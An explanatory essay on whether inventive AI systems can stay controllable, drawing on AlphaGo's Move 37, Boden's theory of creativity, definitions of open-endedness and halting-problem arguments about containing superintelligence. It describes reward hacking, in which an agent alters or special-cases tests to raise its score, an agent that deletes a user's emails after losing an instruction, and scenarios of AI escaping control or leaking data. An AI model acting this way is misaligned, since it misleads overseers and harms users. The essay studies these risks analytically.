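# Can an AI system be creative and still controllable?

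## What do "creative" and "controllable" mean for an AI system?

A creative AI system produces things, such as proofs, drug molecules, melodies or game strategies, that are new and valuable by some stated standard. A controllable system stays within the limits people set and can be steered and corrected. AI researchers have wanted creativity since the field got its name. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden recalls in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school gave creativity, invention and discovery as aims. Whether a system can be both creative and controllable is an open question, because an inventive system makes things its designers did not foresee, and setting limits seems to need foresight.

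### Move 37

The usual example of machine invention is a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in March 2016, in a Go match it won by four games to one against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and try to surround territory. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. Shoulder hits are common, but this one was on the fifth line from the edge, further in than usual. According to a Go saying that Google DeepMind (2017) quotes in a commentary on another AlphaGo game, the third line is for territory and the fourth is for influence. By that reckoning, pressing from the fifth line lets the opponent take too much territory along the edge.

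Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. In *What was so great about Move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a viewer describes how one of them, Michael Redmond, put the stone on his demonstration board and then shifted it elsewhere, apparently assuming that the person entering the moves had misclicked. Lee spent nearly fifteen minutes on his reply. AlphaGo had first learned from games between human experts, so its makers could estimate how likely a person was to choose a given move. Google put the chance for this one at 1 in 10,000. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculates probabilities, but this move changed his mind, according to Google DeepMind's account of the program.

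The move was surprising, but how good it was is less certain. Hassabis calls it decisive because a hundred or so moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it, but that is probably too strong. The main developer of KataGo, a newer and stronger Go program, disagrees with him, and reports in *What was so great about Move 37* that modern programs' estimates of each side's chances change little around that point and that Lee's answer was sound. *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (American Go E-Journal, 2016) reports that Lee said after the game he had never felt ahead, which also suggests that no single move decided it.

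According to KataGo's developer, a recent KataGo network gives AlphaGo's move a probability of about 25 per cent before it searches ahead. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo makes one other exchange and then plays the same move. A 1 in 10,000 choice for a human player in 2016 is therefore close to routine for a later program. Surprise depends on the observer, meaning the person or model to whom something is new or predictable.

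Move 37 was astonishing, but it broke no rule of Go. AlphaGo could make only legal moves, and a person entered them. The program upset what experts believed about good play while always staying within the limits on what it was allowed to do.

### What makes a thing creative

Boden defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the introduction to her book *The Creative Mind*, she adds that they should also be surprising. Neither novelty nor value is enough alone, since a random string of letters is almost certainly new and a copied proof is still valuable. She also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A schoolchild who comes up with one of Euclid's theorems without having read it has been creative in the first sense, which is the sense a theory of how creativity works has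 to explain.

Her best-known contribution is a division of creativity into three kinds, each of which computers had shown to some degree by 2009.

*Combination* puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as when a physicist compares the atom to the solar system. JAPE, a program that writes punning riddles, does this with a network of more than 30,000 units that records the meaning, sound, spelling and grammar of words. One of its riddles is "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." Picking two words from the network at random is easy, but JAPE also needs rules for which pairs make a joke. Boden thinks combination is the hardest of the three kinds of creativity for a computer to do well, because people use a lifetime's knowledge of the world to judge the pairings.

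*Exploration* means searching an existing style of thought, which Margaret Boden calls a conceptual space, for things that its rules allow but nobody had noticed. The BACON programs, developed from the 1970s onward, searched for patterns in measurements from past scientists' notebooks, trying constants and straight-line relations before ratios and products. They rediscovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law, but their programmers had built in the assumption that nature follows mathematical laws. AlphaGo's Move 37 was also exploration, because it was a new strategy within the rules of Go. Hassabis has a higher standard for true invention, which would require a system to come up with a game as deep as Go.

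*Transformation* changes the space itself, so that people can have ideas the old rules excluded. August Kekulé proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring when chemists thought organic molecules were strings. Boden's main computer example is a graphics program by Karl Sims. It makes random changes to small image-generating programs, sometimes nesting one whole program inside another, and shows the results twelve at a time to a person who picks which ones to breed from. The images often look nothing like their parents. People who try to steer the program towards a colour or shape soon give up because unwanted features keep appearing. The sculptor William Latham built a similar system that allows only minor changes, such as changing the value of a number. His images stay recognisably in his style, yet he says he could not have imagined them himself. Latham used the same technique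 as Sims but accepted less novelty, and he could guide the results.

Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is blurred, because any change of rule, however small, allows something that was impossible before. Some critics deny that a program can transform anything, since its code fixes in advance what kinds of data it can respond to. She answers them with an experiment at the University of Sussex in which an evolutionary program rewired real electronic circuits to find one that oscillates. The program produced a primitive radio receiver that picked up the signal from a nearby computer monitor. Nobody on the team had considered that the circuit might use radio waves.

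Opinions differ on which kinds of creativity current systems can achieve. An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment to bring about some outcome. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that agents built on large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) can achieve combination and exploration but not transformation, because such a model draws its outputs from what people have already written. They base this on how the models work, and concede that nobody knows how to test for transformational creativity and that a test may be impossible.

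### Does the credit go to the programmer?

In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could originate nothing and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out everything his instructions implied. He thought it was a mistake to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all that follows from it. Later in the paper, he compared the machine Lovelace described to an atomic pile below critical size, in which any outside disturbance dies away, and asked whether there could be a machine in which one idea sets off more and more ideas.

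Boden puts the reply more exactly by saying that a computer can do only what its program *enables* it to do, which is much more than its programmer could *tell* it to do. The painter Harold Cohen, who wrote the drawing program AARON, called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one. AARON used colour schemes that he would not have dared to use. Turing's reply and Cohen's experience answer Lovelace's objection about creativity, but they raise a new problem, since the designer is responsible for a program that can do things he never had in mind.

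Whether such a program is "really" creative is, according to Boden, a philosophical question without a clear answer. Franceschelli and Musolesi sort the recent positions into two camps. On the product view, which they call functionalist, a maker is creative if what it makes is new, valuable and surprising, so nature is creative when it makes shells and leaves. On the process view, which they call ontological, the maker must also care about the task for its own sake, learn from its experience and act on intentions. They find that present agents lack all three, so on their account these agents can do something creative without *being* creative.

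If creativity lies in the product, a creative system needs no goals of its own, and people can go on choosing its problems. On the process view, a fully creative system finds its own problems and may drop the ones it was given for others that interest it more, so part of what makes it creative also makes it hard to direct. Franceschelli and Musolesi draw this conclusion, recommending work on better products and warning that real intrinsic motivation could let agents escape human control. They support the warning with reasoning and no experiment, though it is hard to see how a system could choose its own tasks and also reliably do the ones people set. The product view is more useful for questions of safety, because what a system makes and does is what affects other people, whatever its inner life.

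### Four things that "control" can mean

People who say that an AI system is or is not under control may be talking about quite different things.

They may mean that they can *predict its outputs*. At move 37 nobody in the commentary room could do that.

"Controllable" may mean that people can *keep a system's effects within bounds*. A bound is a limit that designers or users set on what a system may do or cause. Some bounds are explicit, like the rules of Go. Others are only assumed. For example, an employer assumes that a new accountant will not read private letters, even though the contract doesn't mention it. AlphaGo always stayed within its bounds because it had no means of leaving them.

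*Steering* is a user's ability to get what they ask for. AlphaGo offered little of it, because it played to win and spectators had no way to request an instructive or beautiful game instead.

Lastly, control includes the power to *correct or stop* the system, which means people can halt it, undo what it has done or change how it will behave without the system resisting. This is easy for a program that only outputs the next move. It gets harder once a system can act on its surroundings between human checks.

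Prediction is the only aspect of control that appears to conflict with creativity. An investment firm can employ a manager who buys shares that nobody else at the firm would have thought of. It can restrict her to certain markets, tell her what kind of return it wants, and dismiss her. The firm has all this control without knowing what she will buy, and if it did know, it would have little reason to employ her. For safety, controlling an AI system likewise means being able to bound, steer and correct it, which does not require predicting each output.

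Ordinary users feel the conflict between creativity and control when they steer a system. In *Enhancing Human Creativity with Aptly Uncontrollable Generative AI*, Hauhio describes people who use tools that turn a written prompt into a picture or text. They want the tool to produce what they have in mind but also to surprise them. Hauhio treats the tool as a mapping from a space of prompts to a space of artifacts (anything the system produces). The user searches the space of artifacts by changing the prompt, and relies on a mental model of the tool to guess what a new prompt will produce.

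The account comes with measures. Let A be the set of artifacts from one session, C the set of those that would meet the user's goal, and V the set of those she would find valuable. Then

- control coefficient = |A ∩ C| / |A|
- value coefficient = |A ∩ V| / |A|
- meaningful control coefficient = |A ∩ C ∩ V| / |A|

Suppose she generates twenty pictures. Twelve show what she asked for (a coefficient of 0.6), ten are good (0.5), and seven are both (0.35). Hauhio is interested in the three good pictures that don't show what she asked for. If one of them leads her to change her goal, her own conceptual space has shifted, which is transformation in Boden's sense. She would have to do all the exploring herself if the tool always produced what she asked for, and she would have no part in the work if it ignored her prompts. Hauhio calls tools between these extremes "aptly uncontrollable".

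The right balance depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to express her own idea needs a high meaningful control coefficient, while someone looking for new material can accept a lower control coefficient as long as the value stays high. The coefficients also vary between users and over time. As a user's mental model of the tool improves, the tool becomes more controllable for her and presumably less surprising. Hauhio proposes the coefficients but doesn't measure them on real tools, so for now they are a clear way to describe the trade-off.

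In this trade, the user gives up the ability to predict the output and some of her ability to steer it. If she gets an unexpected picture, she can delete it. Tolerating unwanted outputs in the same way would be a poor policy for a system that sends emails or runs laboratory equipment, because its outputs have effects before anyone has judged them.

### Objectives and reward hacking

Many inventive systems work towards an objective, a measure that a search or training process is meant to increase. In reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Google DeepMind explains that AlphaGo combined two neural networks, one to select the next move and one to predict the winner. AlphaGo started with human games, then played thousands of games against versions of itself and learned from its mistakes.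 Its objective was to win, but the objective did not specify how, so AlphaGo could find moves that no human teacher would have recommended.

In Go, the objective matches what the designers want, because they only want the system to win by the rules. Few tasks are like this. Suppose a company trains an agent to write software and scores it by the share of automatic tests that its programs pass. The agent can raise its score by writing good programs, by writing programs that recognise the tests and return the expected answers, or by altering the tests. The last two are examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not want. Training on the score alone does not distinguish a hack from an honest solution, because both raise the score. The hack may even be new, surprising and, by the stated standard, valuable.

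Boden found the root of the problem in computer art. She observes that it is relatively easy to get a program to transform images, but hard to state one's aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to select among the results. Sims did not know which visual qualities to favour, so he left the choice to a person. A designer who wants the system to run unattended has to write down some measure of quality, and the search can sacrifice anything that measure leaves out.

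### The inseparability claim

The same process can produce both a brilliant move and a reward hack. This gives some support to a general suspicion about creative machines, that any system that can invent can also act outside expected bounds. This report calls it the inseparability claim. The argument is that inventing means reaching something nobody foresaw, and people set bounds according to what they foresee.

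Part of the argument's appeal comes from the word "expected", which can refer to a prediction or a requirement. A weather forecaster who expects rain is making a prediction, while a parent who expects a teenager home by eleven is setting a requirement. Move 37 went against predictions but broke no requirement. An invention has to differ from what somebody predicted, but that doesn't mean it has to violate anyone's requirements.

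A bound also doesn't have to anticipate every case it covers. The rules of Go applied to Move 37 although nobody who made them had imagined that move, and a rule that no data may leave a certain computer applies to programs that nobody has written yet. The argument is stronger against bounds that people assume but never state. The Sussex team had not barred their evolving circuit from using the computer monitor, because it had not occurred to them that a circuit could use one.

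The inseparability claim also conflates capacity, which is what a system can do, with disposition, which is what it tends to do when it can. A locksmith has the capacity to burgle houses but usually no disposition to. The strong form of the claim is that an inventive system *will* cross its bounds, given time and opportunity, and the weak form is only that it *could*. An inventive system that had many chances to cross its bounds and did not take them would count against the strong form but not against the weak form, because good conduct does not show inability. Only a system that invents while unable to take the forbidden actions would refute the weak form.

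AlphaGo is such a system, so neither form of the claim can be true of every inventive system. A defender can fairly answer that designers can list every possible action in Go, and that the worry was always about general agents with access to computers, money or laboratories, whose possible actions nobody can list. This narrower claim is reasonable, but it attributes the danger to what a system has access to rather than to its inventiveness. Franceschelli and Musolesi come close to the original claim when they warn about escape from human control, but they attribute the danger to a system having its own interests.

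The weak form is easy to believe for a general agent, because a system that can write any program can write a harmful one. If only the weak form is true, such an agent may still be safe, provided that its disposition is good and that outside barriers hold when its disposition fails. If the strong form is also true, no training will produce a good enough disposition, and designers who want the agent's inventions will have to restrict what it can reach.

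## Must an inventive system be unpredictable?

An invention differs from what somebody predicted, so an inventive system has to surprise someone. A stronger claim is that a system that keeps inventing becomes ever harder to predict, so nobody can vouch for its safety in advance. Recent papers state this claim mathematically, so readers can check each step of the argument.

### A definition of endless novelty

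The definition behind the claim comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). Under this definition, a system is open-ended to a given observer if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. Roughly, the artifacts keep surprising the observer but make sense to her afterwards.

The system produces artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts a later one, X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how bad that prediction turns out to be, and E[…] is an average over any chance in the system. The sequence is *novel* if

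∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, freeze the observer's knowledge at any time t and pick any later artifact T. There is always a still later artifact, T′, that she would predict worse. The sequence is *learnable* if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

This means that an observer who has seen more of the earlier artifacts (t′ rather than t) always predicts artifact T better.

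Suppose a program designs one paper aeroplane a day, and each observer assigns probabilities to the possible designs before she sees them. Her loss is 1 bit if she gave the actual design a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, 3 bits for 1/8, and so on. The losses might look like this:

| Designs seen so far | Loss on design 2 | Loss on design 3 | Loss on design 4 | Loss on design 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
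| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 1 |

The losses rise along each row (novelty) and fall down each column (learnability). If the pattern continues forever, the program is open-ended for these observers. An observer who stopped looking after the first day gives the fifth design a probability of 1/16, while one who kept looking gives it 1/2.

Random noise fails the test. Nobody can predict the roll of a fair die, but the loss is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, on every roll, so no later roll is harder to predict than the next one. Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television that shows random static. Once a viewer has learned how the static is distributed, there is no novelty left. If somebody keeps switching the set to a channel with unrelated statistics, the novelty returns, but learnability is lost because the old channels don't help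 her predict the new one.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. According to Hughes and colleagues, AlphaGo's successive strategies during training were open-ended for expert players because the program kept finding new ways to beat even people who had studied its earlier play. An oracle that knew perfect play would find nothing new in those strategies, and an average amateur would at some point stop learning from them. The answer can also change over time. AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off.

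Other researchers have taken up the definition. *ROTATE* (2025), for example, presents a method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners and argues that the method satisfies both conditions. But Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. The objection is fair for creativity, since a creative system has to make things that are valuable as well as new. Conversely, a system that makes one great invention and then stops is creative but not open-ended, so conclusions drawn from the definition apply only to systems that keep inventing indefinitely.

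### From surprise to danger

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt the definition and argue that open-ended systems are intrinsically unpredictable, which limits people's ability to anticipate harm. Their main concern is with agents built on large language models. Their argument starts from the novelty formula. With a loss like the one in bits, a higher loss means that the observer gave the artifact a lower probability. So whatever she knows today, there will always be later artifacts that she thinks less likely. They imagine a system that produces scientific discoveries. Many may be harmless, but one might help somebody make a dangerous biological agent, and it is hard to foresee at the outset which discoveries will come.

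The step from novelty to unpredictability is valid because it restates the definition in terms of probability, but the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The losses have to keep rising, but the increases can shrink. For example, losses of 1.5, 1.67, 1.75 and 1.8 bits, approaching 2 without reaching it, would satisfy the novelty formula, even though the observer would always have given the actual design a probability above 1/4.

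To get from unpredictability to danger, Sheth and colleagues need a measure of harm. They write h(A) for the harm an artifact A does, which is zero or more, and M_t for the observer's state of knowledge at time t. The estimated risk of a future artifact A_t′ is then

R_t(A_t′) = E[h(A_t′) | M_t]

which is the harm she expects from it, given what she knows at time t. She counts it as acceptably safe if this risk is no more than a threshold ε. A safety certificate fails if

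∃ t < t′ < t*: R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

So one artifact passes and a later one fails. The formula reflects the idea that a certificate based on today's artifacts can stop being valid as the system produces stranger ones.

The formula does not quite express that thought. Both risks have the subscript t, so the same observer estimates both from the same knowledge. She already expects the later artifact to be too harmful and can refuse it now. In the more worrying case, she rates every future artifact as safe and is wrong. To describe that case, the formula would have to compare her estimate with the harm the artifact actually does.

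That is easy to repair. The larger problem is that the formula describes a failure without giving any reason to expect one, because h appears in neither the novelty condition nor the learnability condition. Sheth and colleagues concede that a similar formula, about alignment with human values instead of harm, cannot be derived from novelty and learnability alone. The formula about harm cannot be derived from them either.

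The aeroplane example shows that two equally surprising programs can differ in how harmful their designs are. Suppose the threshold ε is 5 and every paper aeroplane has a harm of 1, since a folded sheet of paper can do little damage whatever its shape. A second program is just as surprising but may use any material, and its later designs have motors and fuel.

| Design | Loss for an observer who stopped after design 1 | Harm, paper only | Harm, any material |
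|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 8 |

Both programs have the same losses, but the paper program's certificate never lapses, while the other program's lapses at design 5. In general, if no artifact a system can produce can do more harm than ε, the expected harm cannot exceed ε, however badly the observer predicts.

Few useful systems are as harmless as one that designs paper aeroplanes. A program that proposes new molecules could do much more harm if a laboratory makes them. Unpredictability is a real concern here because it weakens the evidence from testing. Tests on the first hundred molecules are a good guide to the next hundred only if the two groups are alike, and a system that keeps producing novelty will eventually produce molecules unlike those already tested. These molecules are not more harmful just because they are surprising,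 but the earlier tests are a weaker guide to their safety.

Sheth and colleagues also cite a reported incident with OpenClaw, software for running AI agents. A process that condenses an agent's working memory discarded an instruction to ask before acting. The agent then started deleting a user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. This was a serious failure of control, but it is poor evidence about novelty, because deleting emails is a familiar action and an agent with no inventiveness could lose an instruction in the same way.

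### Speed, novelty and safety

In the same paper, Sheth and colleagues make the bolder claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily makes the third worse. They call this the "impossible triangle". Speed is how fast the system generates artifacts, novelty is how original those artifacts are, and safety is how well the system keeps to its constraints and avoids harm.

They assert this without deriving it. They define no scale for the three quantities and offer one real case in support. OpenClaw reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, its registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. Without a slower or less original product for comparison, these figures cannot show that speed or novelty caused the vulnerabilities.

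The triangle is false as a general law. The paper aeroplane program could run twice as fast and produce stranger designs, and each design's harm would still be 1. ELLIS Institute Tübingen, where one of the paper's authors works, summarised the paper in *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026), which makes the weaker claim that tight constraints *may* limit creativity.

But something like the triangle does follow if safety depends on a person who checks every artifact. Suppose that checking takes two hours for each bit of surprise, and that the supervisor works 40 hours a week. She can check twenty designs a week at 1 bit each, or five at 4 bits each. If the program produces more than that, some designs go out unchecked. With r designs a week, n bits of surprise in each, c hours of checking per bit and H working hours, the condition for checking everything is

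r × n × c ≤ H

Producing designs faster and making them more novel both use the same checking hours. Quicker checking lowers c and more staff raise H, so the limit can move. A bound such as "paper only" avoids the problem, because it applies to every design without anyone having to understand it.

Sheth and colleagues are less sweeping in their practical advice. They accept freer exploration in art and games, where failures do little harm, and ask for tighter limits in science and robotics.

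### What a supervisor can learn

By definition, an open-ended system must be learnable as well as unpredictable, but the argument for unpredictability leaves out learnability. Learnability helps a supervisor who has time to study the system's designs. In the first table, an observer who studied only the first design has a loss of 4 bits on the fifth, while one who studied the first four has a loss of 1 bit. A supervisor could therefore halt the program every few designs, study what it has made and restart it.

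Hughes and colleagues think people must be able to keep learning to oversee such a system, and need at least a partial understanding of what it makes to direct it. If the system advanced beyond what people could learn, it would by definition no longer be open-ended for them. The example of Go is somewhat encouraging, because people can improve their results against AlphaGo by studying how it plays.

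The learnability condition guarantees less than this, however. It requires a supervisor who has seen more designs to predict better than one who has seen fewer, but it doesn't require either to predict well. Suppose a supervisor who has seen t designs predicts design T with a loss of 2T − t bits. The loss rises with T and falls with t, so the system is both novel and learnable. Yet a supervisor who has seen every earlier design faces a loss of 3 bits on the second design, 4 on the third, 5 on the fourth and 6 on the fifth. Her predictions get worse even though she learns from each design. To rule this out, the definition would need an extra condition, such as a limit on the loss of a supervisor who has seen every earlier design.

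Human limits matter too. The t in the formulas counts artifacts, not hours, but nobody can study a thousand designs an hour. People also forget. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles until her memory is full. If she then forgets what a derivative is, an article on the chain rule becomes harder for her, even though she has read more.

An observer also learns only about the features that her loss measures. She may become very good at predicting how far each aeroplane will fly and never notice that the glue gives off toxic fumes. If the aim is safety, her loss should measure the features that bear on harm. Even then, the artifacts she sees may leave large gaps. Hughes and colleagues mention researchers who searched for ways to beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, and found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.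 A system can keep producing novel and learnable play without ever covering the whole game.

### Predicting the win but not the move

Weak chess players facing a champion cannot predict his next move, but they know they will lose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, and an editor told him that nobody could write it.

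Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an online encyclopedia entry, explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play as well as it did by making those moves herself. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict its moves. But they knew that it would try to win and was good at winning, so they could predict the result better than the moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that this limit applies only "without machine aid". A second computer running the same program could show the programmers a move before the first one plays it.

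The entry compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, a human opponent assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. She is equally uncertain about both players' next moves, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she concludes that the move is stronger than she realized and becomes less confident of winning. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably a blunder, so her confidence rises.

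A commenter on the LessWrong post *expected creative surprises* makes a related point about an opponent who moves completely at random. Observers can't predict his moves but can predict that he will lose, and each surprising move makes his defeat more certain. Surprise alone is therefore not enough to predict what a system will bring about. Observers can forecast the outcome here because they know how the player chooses his moves and how skilled he is.

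Zhu and Van Roy's alternative definition of open-endedness expresses the same idea mathematically. For each level of average reward, they ask how little information about its environment an agent would need to earn it. With eight slot machines, three bits are always enough, because they can identify any one of the eight. They call an environment open-ended if an agent can keep reaching rewards that require more information, with the amount required growing in proportion to time. Their example amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch adds a hidden amount to the reward when it is on, and the amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so only about one switch in six is worth turning on. The agent finds the good ones by trying them.

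The designer does not know the hidden amounts either. If the agent's choice of switches reflects a thousand bits of information that she lacks, then by a standard result in information theory she is at least a thousand bits uncertain about that choice. Surprise therefore follows from Zhu and Van Roy's definition, although they do not mention it there. The designer can still predict that an agent that learns well will earn more over time, and she can be sure that a switch she has disconnected will do nothing.

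Designers can set limits in advance on an inventive agent's results, or on the kinds of move it may make, as the rules of chess do, even though they cannot approve each move before the agent finds it. They have to set those limits explicitly, because knowing an agent's goal gives no assurance about anything outside that goal. *Belief in Intelligence* describes a visitor in a strange city whose friend is driving him to the airport. The visitor cannot predict the turns, but he can be confident of arriving. Knowing the destination does not tell him whether his friend will run a red light on the way. He can predict that too if he knows his friend also cares about the law.

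The forecast also has to be about the agent's actual objective. Where reward hacking is possible, a more skilled agent is more certain to get a high score but no more certain to do the work honestly.

Sheth and colleagues accept that a fixed reward makes an ordinary reinforcement-learning system more predictable, but argue that open-ended systems lack anything comparable. Some do lack a fixed objective, but the definition Sheth and colleagues adopted does not require this. AlphaGo, the first open-ended system that Hughes and colleagues describe, had the fixed objective of winning. The warning about unpredictability is much stronger for a search with no fixed objective, because there is no equivalent of winning to predict.

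### Strategies nobody can list

Vingean uncertainty is about which action an agent will take. A related problem is knowing which actions are open to it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable within the game but easy to contain in the wider world, where the novice knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over.

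In a small enough domain, superior intelligence makes no difference. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But a system can be uncontainable without being clever if it searches possibilities that people find hard to think about. Yudkowsky suggests that most stories of algorithms doing surprising things are examples of this.

If nobody can list all of an agent's possible strategies, a list of forbidden ones will have gaps. A company might ban its agent from emailing customer records, posting them online or copying them to a memory stick, but the agent could still leak them in a way the company did not think of. The company would do better to keep the records off the agent's computer.

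The company's confidence in that bound, like the novice's confidence that the board will stay upright, depends on knowing how the system connects to the world. Yudkowsky jokingly describes a program that plays noughts and crosses but can switch its transistors so that they act as a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. The evolved circuit at Sussex did become a radio receiver, though nobody had planned it. Designers who limit what a system can reach no longer need to foresee its inventions, but they still need to foresee its channels to the outside. The list of channels is usually much shorter, but designers can still get it wrong.

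People can also check each plan before the agent carries it out, but this offers limited protection if the agent is uncontainable in Yudkowsky's *strong* sense. Such an agent knows facts that people do not, and uses them in strategies that people would not recognise as successful even if they saw them beforehand. A person in the eleventh century could understand cooling a house with river water, but he would not see why an air conditioner should work from a sketch of it, because he would not know the physics behind it.

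He could still insist on a trial in an empty house, and check that the room gets cooler and nothing catches fire. So a limit on effects can work even when the person who sets it doesn't understand the strategy, provided he can observe the effects that matter. He couldn't detect damage to the ozone layer, so a machine that leaked a refrigerant that causes it would pass every test he could think of.

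## Is there a proof that a general inventor cannot be controlled?

Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can answer certain questions about computer programs. Several groups of researchers have used this result to argue that nobody can fully control a superintelligent or even a generally intelligent AI system. If they are right, something like the inseparability claim has been proved for the systems that worry people most.

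### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish, such as one that counts down from ten to zero, and others run forever, such as one that counts upwards without limit. The halting problem is to find a method that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will stop.

Running a program and watching it cannot always settle whether it will halt, because a program that is still running may stop later. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a machine with only five internal states that halts after 47,176,870 steps. An observer who gave up after forty million steps might have concluded that it runs forever.

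Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether any given program will eventually halt. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the example of a library catalogue that predicts whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up the prediction for his own book and does the opposite, so the catalogue is wrong whatever it predicts.

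The same trick works with programs. Suppose a program called Halts could perfectly predict whether any program would stop on a given input. We could then write a program called Contrary, which reads the text of any program and uses Halts to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary runs forever if Halts predicts that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. When Contrary reads its own text, it does the opposite of what Halts predicts it will do, so a perfect predictor cannot exist.

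Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Whether a program halts is one such question. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, shows that every question about what a program computes is also undecidable, provided that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. One example from Melo and colleagues is "Does this program ever output the letter X?" The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, since anyone can check how long it is or whether it contains a certain word.

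"Does this program ever harm anyone?" is a question about behaviour, and the answer differs between programs. It therefore seems to be undecidable too.

### A harm test for a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the best human minds. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. The strategy needs a test that can decide from the machine's program and the state of the world whether running the program will harm people.

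They show that no such test can exist. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program with two instructions:

1. Run T on input I.
2. Harm humans.

The computer reaches the second instruction only if T finishes, so the new program is harmful exactly when T halts. Anyone with a perfect test for harm could use it to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

To extend the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and his colleagues assume that the machine can run any program and can take at least one action that harms people. According to Yuan (2021), Alfonseca also thinks it will be impossible to fully control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems as intelligent as people in many fields. He compares this to asking whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances.

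The proof is valid, but it does not depend on creativity. Its dangerous program has two instructions and invents nothing. The theorem concerns what a test can establish beforehand, and a program can stay harmless forever even if no general test could certify it. So the theorem does not show that an inventive system *will* cross its bounds, and it assumes that such a system *could*.

### What the theorem still allows

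In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replies that engineers need to judge only the particular program they are about to run, not arbitrary programs. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The five-state machines are another example. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 of them had not been proved to run forever. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases in 2024, though the general problem remains undecidable.

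Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply, so they assume a machine that can run any program. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, and that it would hardly need to, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. This argument is persuasive about what is possible in principle but less reassuring in practice, as CSER admits, because a complex program can have unintended consequences even when no theorem rules out predicting them.

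The theorem also rules out only a test that makes no mistakes in either direction. Suppose an inspector approves a program only if she can prove within a week that it is harmless, and blocks everything else. She never approves a harmful program, which is consistent with the theorem. But the theorem implies that she will also block some harmless programs because she cannot find a proof in time. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate tests are possible, with an error rate that may be very small but not zero. The inspector can keep all her errors on the cautious side, but some inventions will be lost, and the theorem gives no estimate of how many.

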